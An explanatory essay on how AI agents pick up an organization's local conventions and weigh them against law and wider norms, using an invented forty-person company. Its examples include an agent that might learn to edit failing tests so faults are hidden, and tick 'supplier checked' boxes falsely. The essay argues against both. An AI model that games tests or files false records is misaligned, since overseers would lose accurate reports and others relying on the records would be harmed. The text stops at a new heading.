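# How AI agents should learn an organization's local conventions and weigh them against general norms

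## What local conventions are and how an AI agent picks them up

Local conventions are practices that hold in one organization or team and could have been different, such as how files are named or how purchases are approved. Organizations write some of them down, and new employees learn the rest by watching colleagues, asking questions and sometimes making mistakes. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by sending messages, editing files or making payments, encounters the same conventions when a company puts it to work. It also brings general norms, which are standards that apply well beyond one organization: law, professional duty, common morality and the agent's trained defaults, the behaviors its developer trained into it.

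Imagine a company of forty people whose agent pays suppliers and fixes code. Nobody has given the agent a handbook. From the company's records, and from working alongside the staff, it can observe four practices:

- (a) Payment memos start with a project code.
- (b) Invoices under $500 go out without a second approval.
- (c) When an automated test fails, staff often edit the test. (Such a test is a short program that checks whether the main code still does what it should, so editing it can silence the warning and leave the fault in place.)
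- (d) At the end of the month staff tick a box marked "supplier checked" without checking the supplier.

All four are common in the company, but they differ in almost every other way that matters to a newcomer deciding whether to join in. Philosophers and psychologists have developed most of the terms for these differences.

### Convention, norm and habit

According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), the account that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1969 is still arguably the received view of convention. Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people do better by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same restaurant and 0 if they don't.

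For Lewis a convention is a solution to a problem of this sort that a group keeps using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition. A regularity R in what people do in some recurring situation is a convention if five things hold and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

1. all members of the group follow R;
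2. each member expects the others to follow it;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. each would rather have the whole group follow R, provided that no more than one person departs from it;
5. there is an alternative, R′, which nobody can follow at the same time as R, and which each would prefer in the same way if no more than one person departed from that instead.

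The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Practice (a) fits the definition well. The bookkeeper could search memos just as easily if everyone put the invoice number first. But since everyone puts the project code first, a memo in another order gets lost, and no one gains by writing one.

Conventions in real offices don't always fit the definition. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, as in an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. A clerk who has never worked elsewhere may likewise assume that memos everywhere start with project codes. Margaret Gilbert's objection matters more for an agent that learns from records. She describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few members still send them. If she is right that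 this is still a convention, some conventions hardly show up in behaviour.

Other practices need more than matching expectations to survive. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes conventions from social norms by what people expect of one another. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do, and they may be backed by sanctions. A sanction is any reaction that marks behaviour as unacceptable, from an explicit correction to silence or exclusion. People follow a convention because they hold empirical expectations, but they follow a social norm only if they hold normative expectations as well.

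The extra expectation matters where individual and group interests pull apart. Suppose that checking a supplier takes an hour and protects the whole company from fraud. Each clerk would most like the others to check while skipping the chore. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in Bicchieri's analysis a norm changes the payoffs. Applied to the clerk, the rankings look like this:

| The clerk | The colleagues | Clerk's ranking without a norm | Clerk's ranking with a norm |
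|---|---|---|---|
| checks | check | second | best |
| skips | check | best | third |
| checks | skip | worst | worst |
| skips | skip | third | second |

Without a norm, a clerk does best by skipping the check, whatever colleagues do. With a norm, the clerk does best by checking if the others check and skipping if they skip, so there are two stable outcomes and a company can get stuck in the worse one. A month of ticked boxes and no checks is stable with or without a norm, so an agent that sees this pattern can't tell whether the company has no norm about checking or has one that everybody has stopped following.

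Habit, the loosest of the three terms, covers whatever people in a group regularly do, whether or not anyone expects it or would object if they didn't. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a later chapter, Bicchieri gives the example that people put up umbrellas when it rains, and would do so even if everyone around them chose to get wet. She calls this a "custom", though in ordinary speech the word covers any established practice. A local convention in an office may be a convention in Lewis's strict sense or a social norm in Bicchieri's. It is local and conventional because another company could do things differently.

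### What people do and what they approve of

In psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) draws a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence people by providing evidence of what is probably sensible. Injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of praise or blame. People confuse the two because others often do what they approve of.

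Their first experiment separated the two in a hospital parking garage. The researchers either littered the floor heavily or cleaned it, and left a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car. There were no bins. Among the 139 returning visitors, 41% of those in the littered garage dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. When a stranger had just thrown down a handbill in front of them, which drew their eyes to the floor, the gap grew to 54% against 6%. The experiment did nothing to alter the widespread disapproval of littering at the time, but evidence that other people littered was enough to lead many visitors to do the same.

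According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a 2021 replication again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering. Cialdini and colleagues had also predicted that one piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering by drawing attention to how clean the place was, but in the replication even a single piece could lead people to litter. The main effect, which did replicate, is the one relevant to practice (d). A shortcut can spread through an office because people see it, even if nobody approved it.

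A practice can also last when most of the group privately dislikes it. Bicchieri describes this as pluralistic ignorance. Members see everyone else conform and conclude that they are alone in their dislike. In a UNICEF study she cites, about half of the caregivers who disapproved of physically punishing children still did it (the median across countries). The conditions she lists for pluralistic ignorance include visible behaviour and a lack of frank discussion, and many month-end routines meet both.

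### Four practices with the same frequency

Suppose the agent reads last quarter's records and finds that staff followed each of the four practices nine times out of ten. For each practice, it could predict that the next employee will follow it, and would usually be right. The frequency is much less useful for deciding what the agent itself should do.

Practice (a) is a coordination device, and the agent should copy it. Practice (b) is a permission, and it is only partly arbitrary. Some threshold makes sense, because a second signature on a $40 invoice costs more than it saves, but the threshold doesn't have to be $500. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses a close parallel in Indian sharecropping. The risk of a failed harvest helps to explain why landowner and labourer share the crop, but a survey of more than 300 villages found that terms were nearly uniform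 within each village and differed between villages, even where soil and rainfall were alike. The count also doesn't show exactly what the permission covers. If every small invoice last quarter came from a long-standing supplier, the records fit "under $500" and "from suppliers we know" equally well.

The count for (c) combines two different acts, because both appear in the records as a changed test file. Sometimes a test fails because a programmer has deliberately changed what the code should do and the test is out of date, so editing the test is the correct repair. At other times the code is broken, and editing the test hides the fault. Practice (d) is a false statement, repeated monthly, that an auditor or a bank may rely on, and the staff may all dislike it.

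Bicchieri notes that practices of different kinds may look identical to an observer, because the difference lies in people's reasons for following them. She suggests asking people what they would do if most of those around them behaved differently, or, better, testing this by experiment. Anagnou and Salge want a test that also works on AI agents, whose inner workings may not resemble human psychology. They count a regularity as a norm only if members' reactions to conformity and deviance keep it going, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the means of reward and punishment to see whether the behaviour stops, and the second by running the group again to see whether it settles on a different behaviour. For instance, if the payment software rejects any memo without a project code, the software rather than the staff may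 be keeping practice (a) going. An agent inside one working company can hardly run either test. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues instead that researchers who study norms among AI agents have to measure expectations, though both approaches require more than counting how often a behaviour occurs.

*Reading the Room* (2026) tests this difficulty in an experiment. An AI newcomer joins a group of agents that enforce one norm, such as using a smiley face in every response, while one member also happens to write in lowercase. The group excludes agents that break the norm and ignores the lowercase. If the newcomer copies the lowercase too, the paper calls this over-imitation.

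### Three channels into the agent

Whether an agent can do better than counting depends on what information it receives. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a company that deploys an agent usually doesn't change them. The agent therefore has to learn about the company from text, which reaches it through three main channels.

One source of local conventions is the agent's current input. Language models adapt to examples and text placed in front of them with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If an agent is shown twelve old payment memos that start with a project code and is asked to write a thirteenth, it will probably start with a code too, although nobody stated the rule. Examples preserve details such as word order, punctuation and tone. If they include the message thread around a payment, they also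 preserve reactions, such as the finance manager's complaint about a missing code. A folder of finished memos has no such complaints and probably leaves out the memo that the manager sent back, so the agent sees the behaviour that survived but none of the corrections that shaped it. The number of examples is also limited by the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and when the session ends the examples are gone unless someone supplies them again.

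Instruction files last longer. These are text files, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explain how a project works and that the agent loads when it starts. A file can state a rule along with its reason and its scope, meaning the situations in which a permission, preference or procedure is meant to apply. Staff can read the file, argue about it and correct it. But it omits whatever people didn't think to write down or didn't want to. For example, no manager is likely to enter practice (d) as an instruction. The file also goes out of date without any visible sign. If the finance manager lowers the limit to $300 in March and nobody edits the file, the agent will keep using $500.

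Persistent memory is the notes or transcripts that an agent carries from one session to the next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, describe how an agent records particular episodes and then distils them into general facts and reusable skills. In their example, a user asks for fewer transfers on a trip to Tokyo, and the system stores both an episode (the user accepted this itinerary) and a preference (trains, fewer transfers). The system can then apply that preference to every later trip, whether or not the user would want it to.

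The same thing can happen in the forty-person company. Suppose a transcript shows the office manager telling the agent to pay a $320 bill from the usual printer at once, because the second approver was on leave. The transcript includes the speaker, the supplier and the reason, but it is long. After a year there are thousands like it, far too many to fit in a context window, so the agent has to search them and work from fragments. If the agent writes itself a note that "invoices under $500 need no second approval", the note is short and easy to find, but it omits the printer, the absent colleague and the name of the person who gave permission. The agent may then apply it more broadly than the permission allowed. The agent can also turn a common practice into a rule when it takes notes. For example, it might see that staff often edit failing tests and write "when a test fails, edit the test",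 a small change in wording that turns an observation into an instruction. Bicchieri remarks that people have an ingrained tendency to slide from what is to what ought to be, and an agent can do the same whenever it writes a note summarizing its own experience.

### Learning custom and giving it weight

How an agent should learn an organization's customs is a separate question from how much weight it should give them. An agent could fully understand practice (d), including who started it and why, and still have to decide whether to tick the box. Sound views about false records, meanwhile, wouldn't keep an agent from getting the memo format wrong.

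One view is that agents should learn conventions by watching how people react when someone keeps or breaks them, which would cover even arbitrary "silly rules" that serve no direct purpose. The other is that people should write conventions down and review them, so that an agent acts on approved text instead of its own guess. Views also differ on how much weight conventions should carry. One is that an agent should follow an organization's custom as a sign of what its principal (the person or body it acts for) wants. The other is that local custom counts only within limits set by wider norms such as law, professional duty and common morality.

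## The view that an agent should follow an organization's custom as a sign of what it wants

Suppose another $320 bill arrives from the usual printer, and this time nobody tells the agent how to handle it. The agent's training may incline it to seek a second approval, but the company's records show that staff pay invoices of this size without one. On the deferential view, the agent should do what the staff do, because their practice is good evidence of what the company wants and the agent is there to carry out the company's wishes.

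The view can apply even to a practice that doesn't look sensible from outside, because the company knows things that the agent can't see. Practice (b) might look careless to a stranger, but perhaps the finance manager compares every payment with the bank statement on Fridays, or the bank caps what the account can pay out in a day. Neither safeguard would appear in a folder of invoices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside it. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing specific policies for its models, but it is also a reason for a newcomer to hesitate before overruling a practice that seems to work.

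The company is also accountable for the result. If it pays a fraudulent $400 invoice, it loses the money and its managers have to explain the loss to the owners. They can raise or lower the limit as they learn how much money they lose to fraud and how much staff time a second signature takes. An agent that insisted on its own idea of sound bookkeeping would take that decision away from them, and from the managers of every other company that used the same model. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow instructions that some people would disagree with. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

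Finally, organizations can't write down everything they want. Trade unions have long used this to their advantage by working to rule, a tactic in which employees do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more. Work slows down, often badly, because the employer relied on many practices it never wrote down. An agent that followed only written instructions would leave out such practices all the time.

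### OpenAI's chain of command

Much of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, concerns how a model should work out what people want. Its central idea is the chain of command, which ranks the sources of instructions. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts root rules at the top. These come only from the Spec, and no one can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers (the people who build an application on the model), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context is enough to change. Files, web pages and tool outputs have no authority of their own.

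In the forty-person company, the IT staff might write the developer instructions and the clerks would be users. The old payment memos would have no authority, so the agent should treat them as information, even if one of them contains an order. But if a clerk writes "pay the printer" without giving the memo format or the number of approvals, the agent can use the old memos to work out what the clerk meant. On this view, custom matters only because it helps the agent interpret an instruction from someone who has authority.

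People can also delegate authority without saying so. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a coding agent to add a feature. The agent should normally follow the project's AGENTS and README files, because the user would expect it to, but it should consider where a file came from. An AGENTS.md file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

Whether an agent can follow a custom without an explicit instruction depends on which default the custom would change. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that context can shift guidelines such as tone and style, but that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An agent could therefore learn practice (a) from a dozen old memos, but it couldn't learn practice (d) from past ticked boxes, because however many there are,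 they aren't an explicit instruction to make a false statement.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first "the foundation of this approach", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so OpenAI does not ask models to defer entirely to whoever is giving the instructions.

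*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI discusses two ways a model can fail to be faithful to intent. A model that reads instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Custom can help with both problems. It tells the agent more than the instruction alone does, and it consists of things people actually did, so it is firmer evidence than the agent's own theory of their deeper wishes.

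A new section of the Spec covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and files. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, picks out several of its principles that apply directly to custom:

- A request made in one situation is not a standing preference unless the user says so. The office manager's order to pay the printer at once therefore set no rule for later bills.
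- The model should keep what a user said apart from what the model inferred.
- An inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If the finance manager asks for two approvals on everything in December, last quarter's records no longer matter.
- An agent that pays invoices automatically should check with someone before paying if the supplier's bank details have changed.

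The last of these shows how narrow a custom can be. Years of prompt payments to the printer are good evidence that the company wants the printer paid, but not that it wants money sent to a new account. Still, almost anyone would stop if the bank details changed. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help in difficult cases. A harder case would be a supplier whose monthly bills have crept up from $200 to $480, each under the limit.

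Mowshowitz also finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so the revision mostly affects how a model should read instructions, not how it should rank their sources. It is less certain how well the models do this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In tests against an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything in the Spec, including personality and tone, so they don't measure how often a model reads an organization's customs correctly.

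### Implied authority and the ranking of evidence in law

Courts faced the same problem with human agents long before AI agents existed. For example, an employer might tell a new bookkeeper to "look after the suppliers" without saying what the bookkeeper is allowed to do.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes agency law, and American courts often follow it. Under section 2.02, agents have authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Lawyers call the unspoken part implied authority. Its extent depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent's authority depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the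 principal's behaviour, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent has no authority of its own in this legal sense. The test is still a useful model. It counts conduct as well as words, which supports the deferential view, but the agent's reading of them must be reasonable when it acts. If the company lost $450 to a fake invoice last week and the finance manager is visibly alarmed, a reasonable bookkeeper would no longer assume that small invoices can be paid with one approval, even if last quarter's records show that they were.

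Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for commercial transactions that American states have enacted with some variations, is more specific about how different kinds of evidence compare. It concerns contracts between two parties. If we treat the company and its agent as the parties, the ranking applies to practice (b) as follows, with the strongest evidence first:

| Evidence | Meaning in the Code | Counterpart for practice (b) |
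|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the parties wrote or said | The finance manager's written instruction about approvals |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under the present contract, which the other party knows about and accepts | The agent has paid small invoices on one approval for months, and the finance manager reads the payment reports without objecting |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties | The agent did the same during a trial period last year |
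| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can expect it | Small firms commonly pay small invoices on one approval |

A newly installed agent has no course of performance. It has only the records of what other people did, which most resemble usage, the weakest kind of evidence in the table. Still, a usage inside the company is better evidence of its wishes than the habits of other firms. The practice becomes stronger evidence once the agent has followed it for some time and someone responsible has seen and accepted the results. An agent can therefore make its early payments easy to notice, for example by listing in each report which invoices had only one approval. This gives the company a chance to object, and if it doesn't, the agent has better evidence of what the company wants.

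Suppose that the company does have a handbook, which nobody had shown the agent, and that it requires two approvals for "all invoices". The Code calls for reading the words and the conduct as consistent with each other whenever that is reasonable, and the express terms prevail only when it isn't. Courts have sometimes applied this rule very broadly. In *Nanakuli Paving & Rock Co. v. Shell Oil Co.* (1981), a paving company in Hawaii had a contract to buy asphalt at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. When Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton, the paver argued that suppliers there customarily held the old price for work that a paver had already bid on, and that Shell had itself done so twice before. The jury agreed, and the appeals court upheld its verdict because a jury could reasonably see the custom as qualifying the written price.

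By the same reasoning, "all invoices" in the handbook might mean all invoices large enough to matter. Section 1-303 also allows a course of performance to show that a party has waived a term, so a finance manager who has watched single approvals go through for a year may have waived the handbook rule. But both arguments hold only if someone with authority knew about the practice and accepted it. If the agent has no sign of that, it should follow the handbook, as it would under OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences don't outrank explicit instructions.

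### Reading preferences from an intact vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander and colleagues, presents a related idea from computer science, developed to address the problem of side effects. It describes a robot that must cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot's designer rewarded it for reaching the other side and forgot to mention the vase, so the robot would knock it over. But people have been walking through the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If they hadn't cared about it, somebody would probably have broken it by now. The robot can infer that they want the vase intact and go around it.

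The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | present state) ∝ P(present state | preferences) × P(preferences)

For each possible set of preferences, the robot estimates how a person who held them would probably have acted beforehand, and how likely those actions were to produce the room it now sees. It then raises the probability of the preferences that make the present room likely. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that people care about the vase and that they don't. Suppose also that people who care never break it, while people who don't care break it on one crossing in ten. If people didn't care, the vase would have had a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving twenty crossings. Since it did survive, the probability that people care rises from 50% to about 89%.

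Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot inferred from apples already in a basket that it should pick more, so the method can infer tasks as well as things to avoid. Offices contain similar evidence of what people want. If every one of 3,000 payment memos starts with a project code, someone has been taking the trouble to put it there, and an agent that reorganized the memos to suit itself would undo that work.

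### When neglect looks like a choice

Much of what an agent finds in a company is there because nobody got round to changing it. A programmer's account may still work six months after they leave, and the list of approved suppliers may include firms that have closed. An agent that treated every lasting feature as a preference would wrongly conclude that the company wants former employees to have access to its code.

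The vase calculation shows why this would be a mistake. A vase on a busy path survives only if people keep taking care, so its survival is evidence that they want it intact. But an old account survives if people do nothing, so it is about as likely to be there if the company forgot it as if the company wants it. Finding it should hardly change the agent's opinion about what the company wants. In a similar case from Shah and colleagues, the vase stood well away from anywhere people would walk. Its survival was therefore no evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot broke it.

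A defender of deference can accept all this and reply that, before treating a practice as a sign of what the organization wants, the agent should consider how likely the same records would be if nobody had been paying attention. By this test, practice (a) is good evidence, because someone has to enter the project codes. Skipped steps are much weaker evidence, because people skip steps when they are busy. The records of practice (b) would look the same whether the company had chosen a $500 limit or its staff had stopped asking for signatures on small bills.

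The legal definition of course of performance offers a way to tell these apart, because it requires that the other party knew of the conduct and had an opportunity to object. If the finance manager sees the single approvals in the payment reports every week and does not object, that is some evidence of acceptance, though weak evidence if the manager has forty other reports to read. Practice (d) fails this test because the ticked boxes make it look as if the checks took place, which hides the practice from the people whose objection would matter. Their silence is therefore not evidence that they accept it, however long it has gone on.

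This reply makes the view more defensible but narrower, since an agent reading records often can't tell who knew what. It also doesn't help if the finance manager knows that the checks aren't happening and is happy about it. In that case, practice (d) is what the manager wants, and anyone who thinks the agent should still refuse needs a reason from outside the organization. Courts have found such reasons even against customs that a whole industry shared.

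### Whose custom counts

The deferential view treats the organization as if it had one set of wishes. Suppose the finance manager introduced the $500 limit so that a second person would check any large payment. The design team finds this tiresome and asks its freelancers to split a $900 bill into two bills of $450. In the records these look like ordinary small invoices, and sending them is a well-established custom of the team. An agent that follows the custom serves the team but defeats the purpose of the limit.

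The Restatement suggests an answer. The principal is the company, and an agent's authority has to come from what the principal has said or done, including how it has divided responsibilities among its staff. A team's custom is therefore good evidence of what the company wants on matters it has left to the team. The designers can decide how to name their files and address their freelancers, but they can't decide what the approval limit is for, just as they couldn't raise it to $1,000 by agreeing among themselves. The same reasoning applies to a single user whose habits differ from everyone else's.

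OpenAI's chain of command helps less with this, because it ranks messages by the channel they arrive through, regardless of the sender's job title. In the 2025 version, developer instructions outrank those of users, and a later message replaces an earlier conflicting one at the same level. If the finance manager and a designer both write to the agent as users, the designer can undo the manager's instruction by sending a conflicting one later. The company can prevent this by stating in the developer instructions who decides what, such as that only the finance manager may change payment limits. But the deferential view was supposed to help where such written rules are missing.

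Sometimes nobody has settled the matter. The finance manager wants every payment to carry two approvals, the operations manager wants suppliers paid the same day, and the owner has never chosen between them. Practice (b) may be an unplanned result of their disagreement. The calculation by Shah and colleagues assumes that one person's preferences explain the state of the room. When two people have conflicting preferences, an agent that used it could conclude that the company has a considered preference for $500 that neither manager holds. The custom is still useful for predicting what will pass without complaint. If the agent needs to know what the company wants, for example because an unusual $490 invoice has arrived, it has to ask someone who can decide.

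## The view that local custom counts only within limits set by wider norms

If the finance manager and the clerks are all content to tick "supplier checked" without checking, an agent that refuses to do the same must rely on a standard that the company didn't set.

The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed integrative social contracts theory to explain where such standards come from, first in a 1994 article and then in their book *Ties That Bind* (1999). They wrote for managers of international firms, who often find that something normal in one country is unacceptable in another. They wanted these managers to respect local practice without having to approve of everything a community does.

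### Moral free space

Social contract theorists such as John Locke and John Rawls justify rules by asking whether people would agree to live under them. Donaldson and Dunfee use two kinds of contract. The macrosocial contract is an imaginary agreement on the ground rules that all rational people would accept for economic life. Microsocial contracts are real, though usually unspoken, agreements within particular communities.

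People drawing up the macrosocial contract would have good reason to leave many questions open. Donaldson and Dunfee (1995), in *Integrative Social Contracts Theory*, complain that business ethics lacks a theory fine-grained enough for problems such as hostile takeovers and plant relocations. Even in smaller matters, a clerk can't tell from a principle of fair dealing whether a supplier who waits sixty days for payment has a grievance, because that depends on what suppliers in the trade expect. Donaldson and Dunfee conclude that the contractors would give each community a "moral free space" in which to make its own norms.

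A community, in their sense, is a group that defines itself, shares tasks, values or goals, and can set ethical norms for its members. Nichols (2009), in *Multiple Communities and Controlling Corruption*, notes that this covers groups as large as the European Community and as small as a few friends who buy lottery tickets together. An agreement among the friends on how to split any winnings is a microsocial contract. The forty-person company and its design team are also communities.

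### Authentic norms

A community's norm has a claim on its members only if it is authentic, meaning that the members really hold it. Scharding and Warren (2022), in *When Workplace Norms Conflict*, quote the test from the 1994 article. A norm is authentic for a recurring situation if:

1. most members of the community approve of complying with it;
2. most members disapprove of deviating from it;
3. well over half of them comply when the situation arises.

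Payment records bear directly only on compliance.

Donaldson and Dunfee also require that members be able to object to a norm (voice) and to leave (exit). Otherwise a manager who frightened everyone into compliance could claim their consent. These rights can be weak in practice, since a clerk may expect to lose the job for complaining or be unable to find another one.

### Hypernorms

An authentic norm can still be bad. In an example that Scharding and Warren discuss, most people at a company approve of its practice of keeping women out of executive posts. Donaldson and Dunfee therefore hold that an authentic norm binds people only if it is compatible with hypernorms, principles so basic that people can judge all other norms by them.

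Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, describes the three categories of hypernorms. Procedural hypernorms protect voice and exit. Structural hypernorms support the institutions a society needs, through rights to property, fair treatment under the law and political participation. Substantive hypernorms express fundamental ideas of what is right and good.

There is no official list of hypernorms, but Donaldson and Dunfee describe eleven kinds of evidence that a principle is one. These include support from major religions and philosophies, global industry standards, the laws of many countries, and an international profession such as accountancy. They also give three kinds of counterevidence, one of which is that applying the principle in the case at hand would violate a widely recognized human right.

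Donaldson and Dunfee count the worldwide condemnation of bribery as evidence that it is wrong, but they don't want the case against it to rest on agreement alone. As Nichols recounts, they begin with the fact that every country makes bribery a crime and every major religion forbids it. They then argue that bribery would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it, because someone who takes a bribe betrays the people who entrusted them with the job. They add that large bribes to elected officials damage other citizens' right to take part in politics, and that corruption destroys the social goods that economic institutions ought to provide.

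### Conflicts between communities

Two communities can each have an authentic norm that breaches no hypernorm and still disagree. *Ties That Bind* offers six rules of thumb for these conflicts:

- A transaction that stays inside one community, and does no significant harm to anyone else, should follow that community's norms.
- If the communities already have a way of settling such conflicts, they should use it, again provided that it does no significant harm to others.
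- The larger or more global the community behind a norm, the more weight the norm deserves.
- Norms that are essential to the economic environment of the transaction outrank norms that could damage it.
- When several norms conflict, a pattern of agreement among them counts in favour of the norms that fit it.
- Precise norms ordinarily outrank vague ones.

The rules can conflict, so whoever applies them has to weigh them together. They work well enough on the design team's habit of splitting a $900 bill into two bills of $450, where three considerations favor the company's $500 limit over the team's norm. The team may sincerely approve of the habit, but the money belongs to the company, so the transaction isn't confined to the team. The company is also the larger community, and its limit is precise.

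### The four practices

Practice (c) has a row for each of the two acts it combines.

| Practice | Is it an authentic norm? | Does it breach a hypernorm? | Does it conflict with a wider community's norms? | Should the agent follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Starting memos with a project code | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (b) Paying invoices under $500 on one approval | It is a permission | No | Only if someone splits a larger bill | Yes, for bills that really are small |
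| (c) Editing a test that is out of date | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (c) Editing a test to hide a fault | Only if staff approve of it | Perhaps, if the fault could injure people | Yes, with those of customers and other programmers | No |
| (d) Ticking "supplier checked" without checking | Only if staff approve of it | Probably | Yes, with those of auditors and banks | No |

Practice (b) fits the test for authenticity awkwardly. If a clerk asks for a second signature on a $40 invoice, colleagues may find it fussy, but they are unlikely to think it wrong. They would, however, disapprove of a $5,000 payment on one signature. The authentic norm is therefore the rule about large invoices, and practice (b) is what that rule leaves people free to do. So an agent breaks no norm by asking for a second signature on a small invoice that looks odd, but it would annoy people every time it left the project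 code off a memo.

If the clerks privately dislike practice (d), it fails the test for authenticity, and custom gives the agent no reason to tick the box. The case is harder if everybody at the company approves. Most of the evidence on Donaldson and Dunfee's list supports a hypernorm against false records, since accountants, legislators and religious teachers widely condemn them. But Donaldson and Dunfee don't treat every duty of honesty as a hypernorm. Scherer points out that they declined to apply truth-telling as one in a market research case where researchers hired by a firm posed as independent.

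The rules about conflicts give the agent a safer reason to leave the box empty, one that doesn't require settling whether honesty in bookkeeping is a hypernorm. Under those rules, the company's norm applies only while it does no significant harm to others, and a bank that lends money relying on these records could lose some of it. Accountants everywhere also form a much larger community than one office, which counts in favor of their norms.

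Much of the case for outside limits rests on people like the bank's staff, who have no voice in the company and can't leave it. There can be many such people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Ethical Inspiration for Marketing Managers*, Prudential Insurance had to pay more than $400 million in 1997 over deceptive sales practices against 10.7 million policyholders. Even if Prudential's sales staff approved of those practices, they couldn't give approval on the policyholders' behalf.

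### The tugboats without working radios

American judges had put a similar limit on custom long before Donaldson and Dunfee wrote. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reproduces the best-known example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

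The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast by radio every morning and evening. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater that day, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it. Neither master heard it because the only receivers on board were their private sets, and both were out of order. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor maintained them.

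Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand didn't accept the trade's common practice as an excuse for the owner. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of such dangers. Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that courts must in the end decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

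Hand's best-known remarks went further than the case required, since he also found that there was "no custom at all" about radios. Some tugs had them and others didn't. Both barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, so the court held tugs and barges jointly liable to the owners of the coal, and each tug paid half the damages for its barge.

Later courts have nonetheless treated custom in the way Hand described. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which Open Casebook prints alongside it, a tenant in New York was badly cut when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. The building's managing agent agreed that landlords who replaced such doors had customarily used safety glass or plastic since at least 1965. New York's highest court held that a jury could rely on this custom to find the landlord negligent. It added that custom is never conclusive, because a jury must still be satisfied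 that the custom itself is reasonable. (The court ordered a new trial for a different reason: the jury had heard about a statute that didn't cover old doors.)

The Uniform Commercial Code lets trade usage help show what two parties agreed. Usage counts for less when the question is what a trade owes to the people it can harm, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. The coal's owners in that case had contracted with the barges' owner, yet they could still recover from the tugs' owner. By the same reasoning, if every small firm ticked "supplier checked" without checking, a bank that lost money could still argue that they had all been careless.

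Hand also relied less on widespread practice than Donaldson and Dunfee, who count global industry standards as evidence for a hypernorm. In 1928 an international association of tug owners might well have declared radios unnecessary, but Hand would have given that declaration little weight compared with the price of a receiver and the size of the danger.

### Disputes about hypernorms

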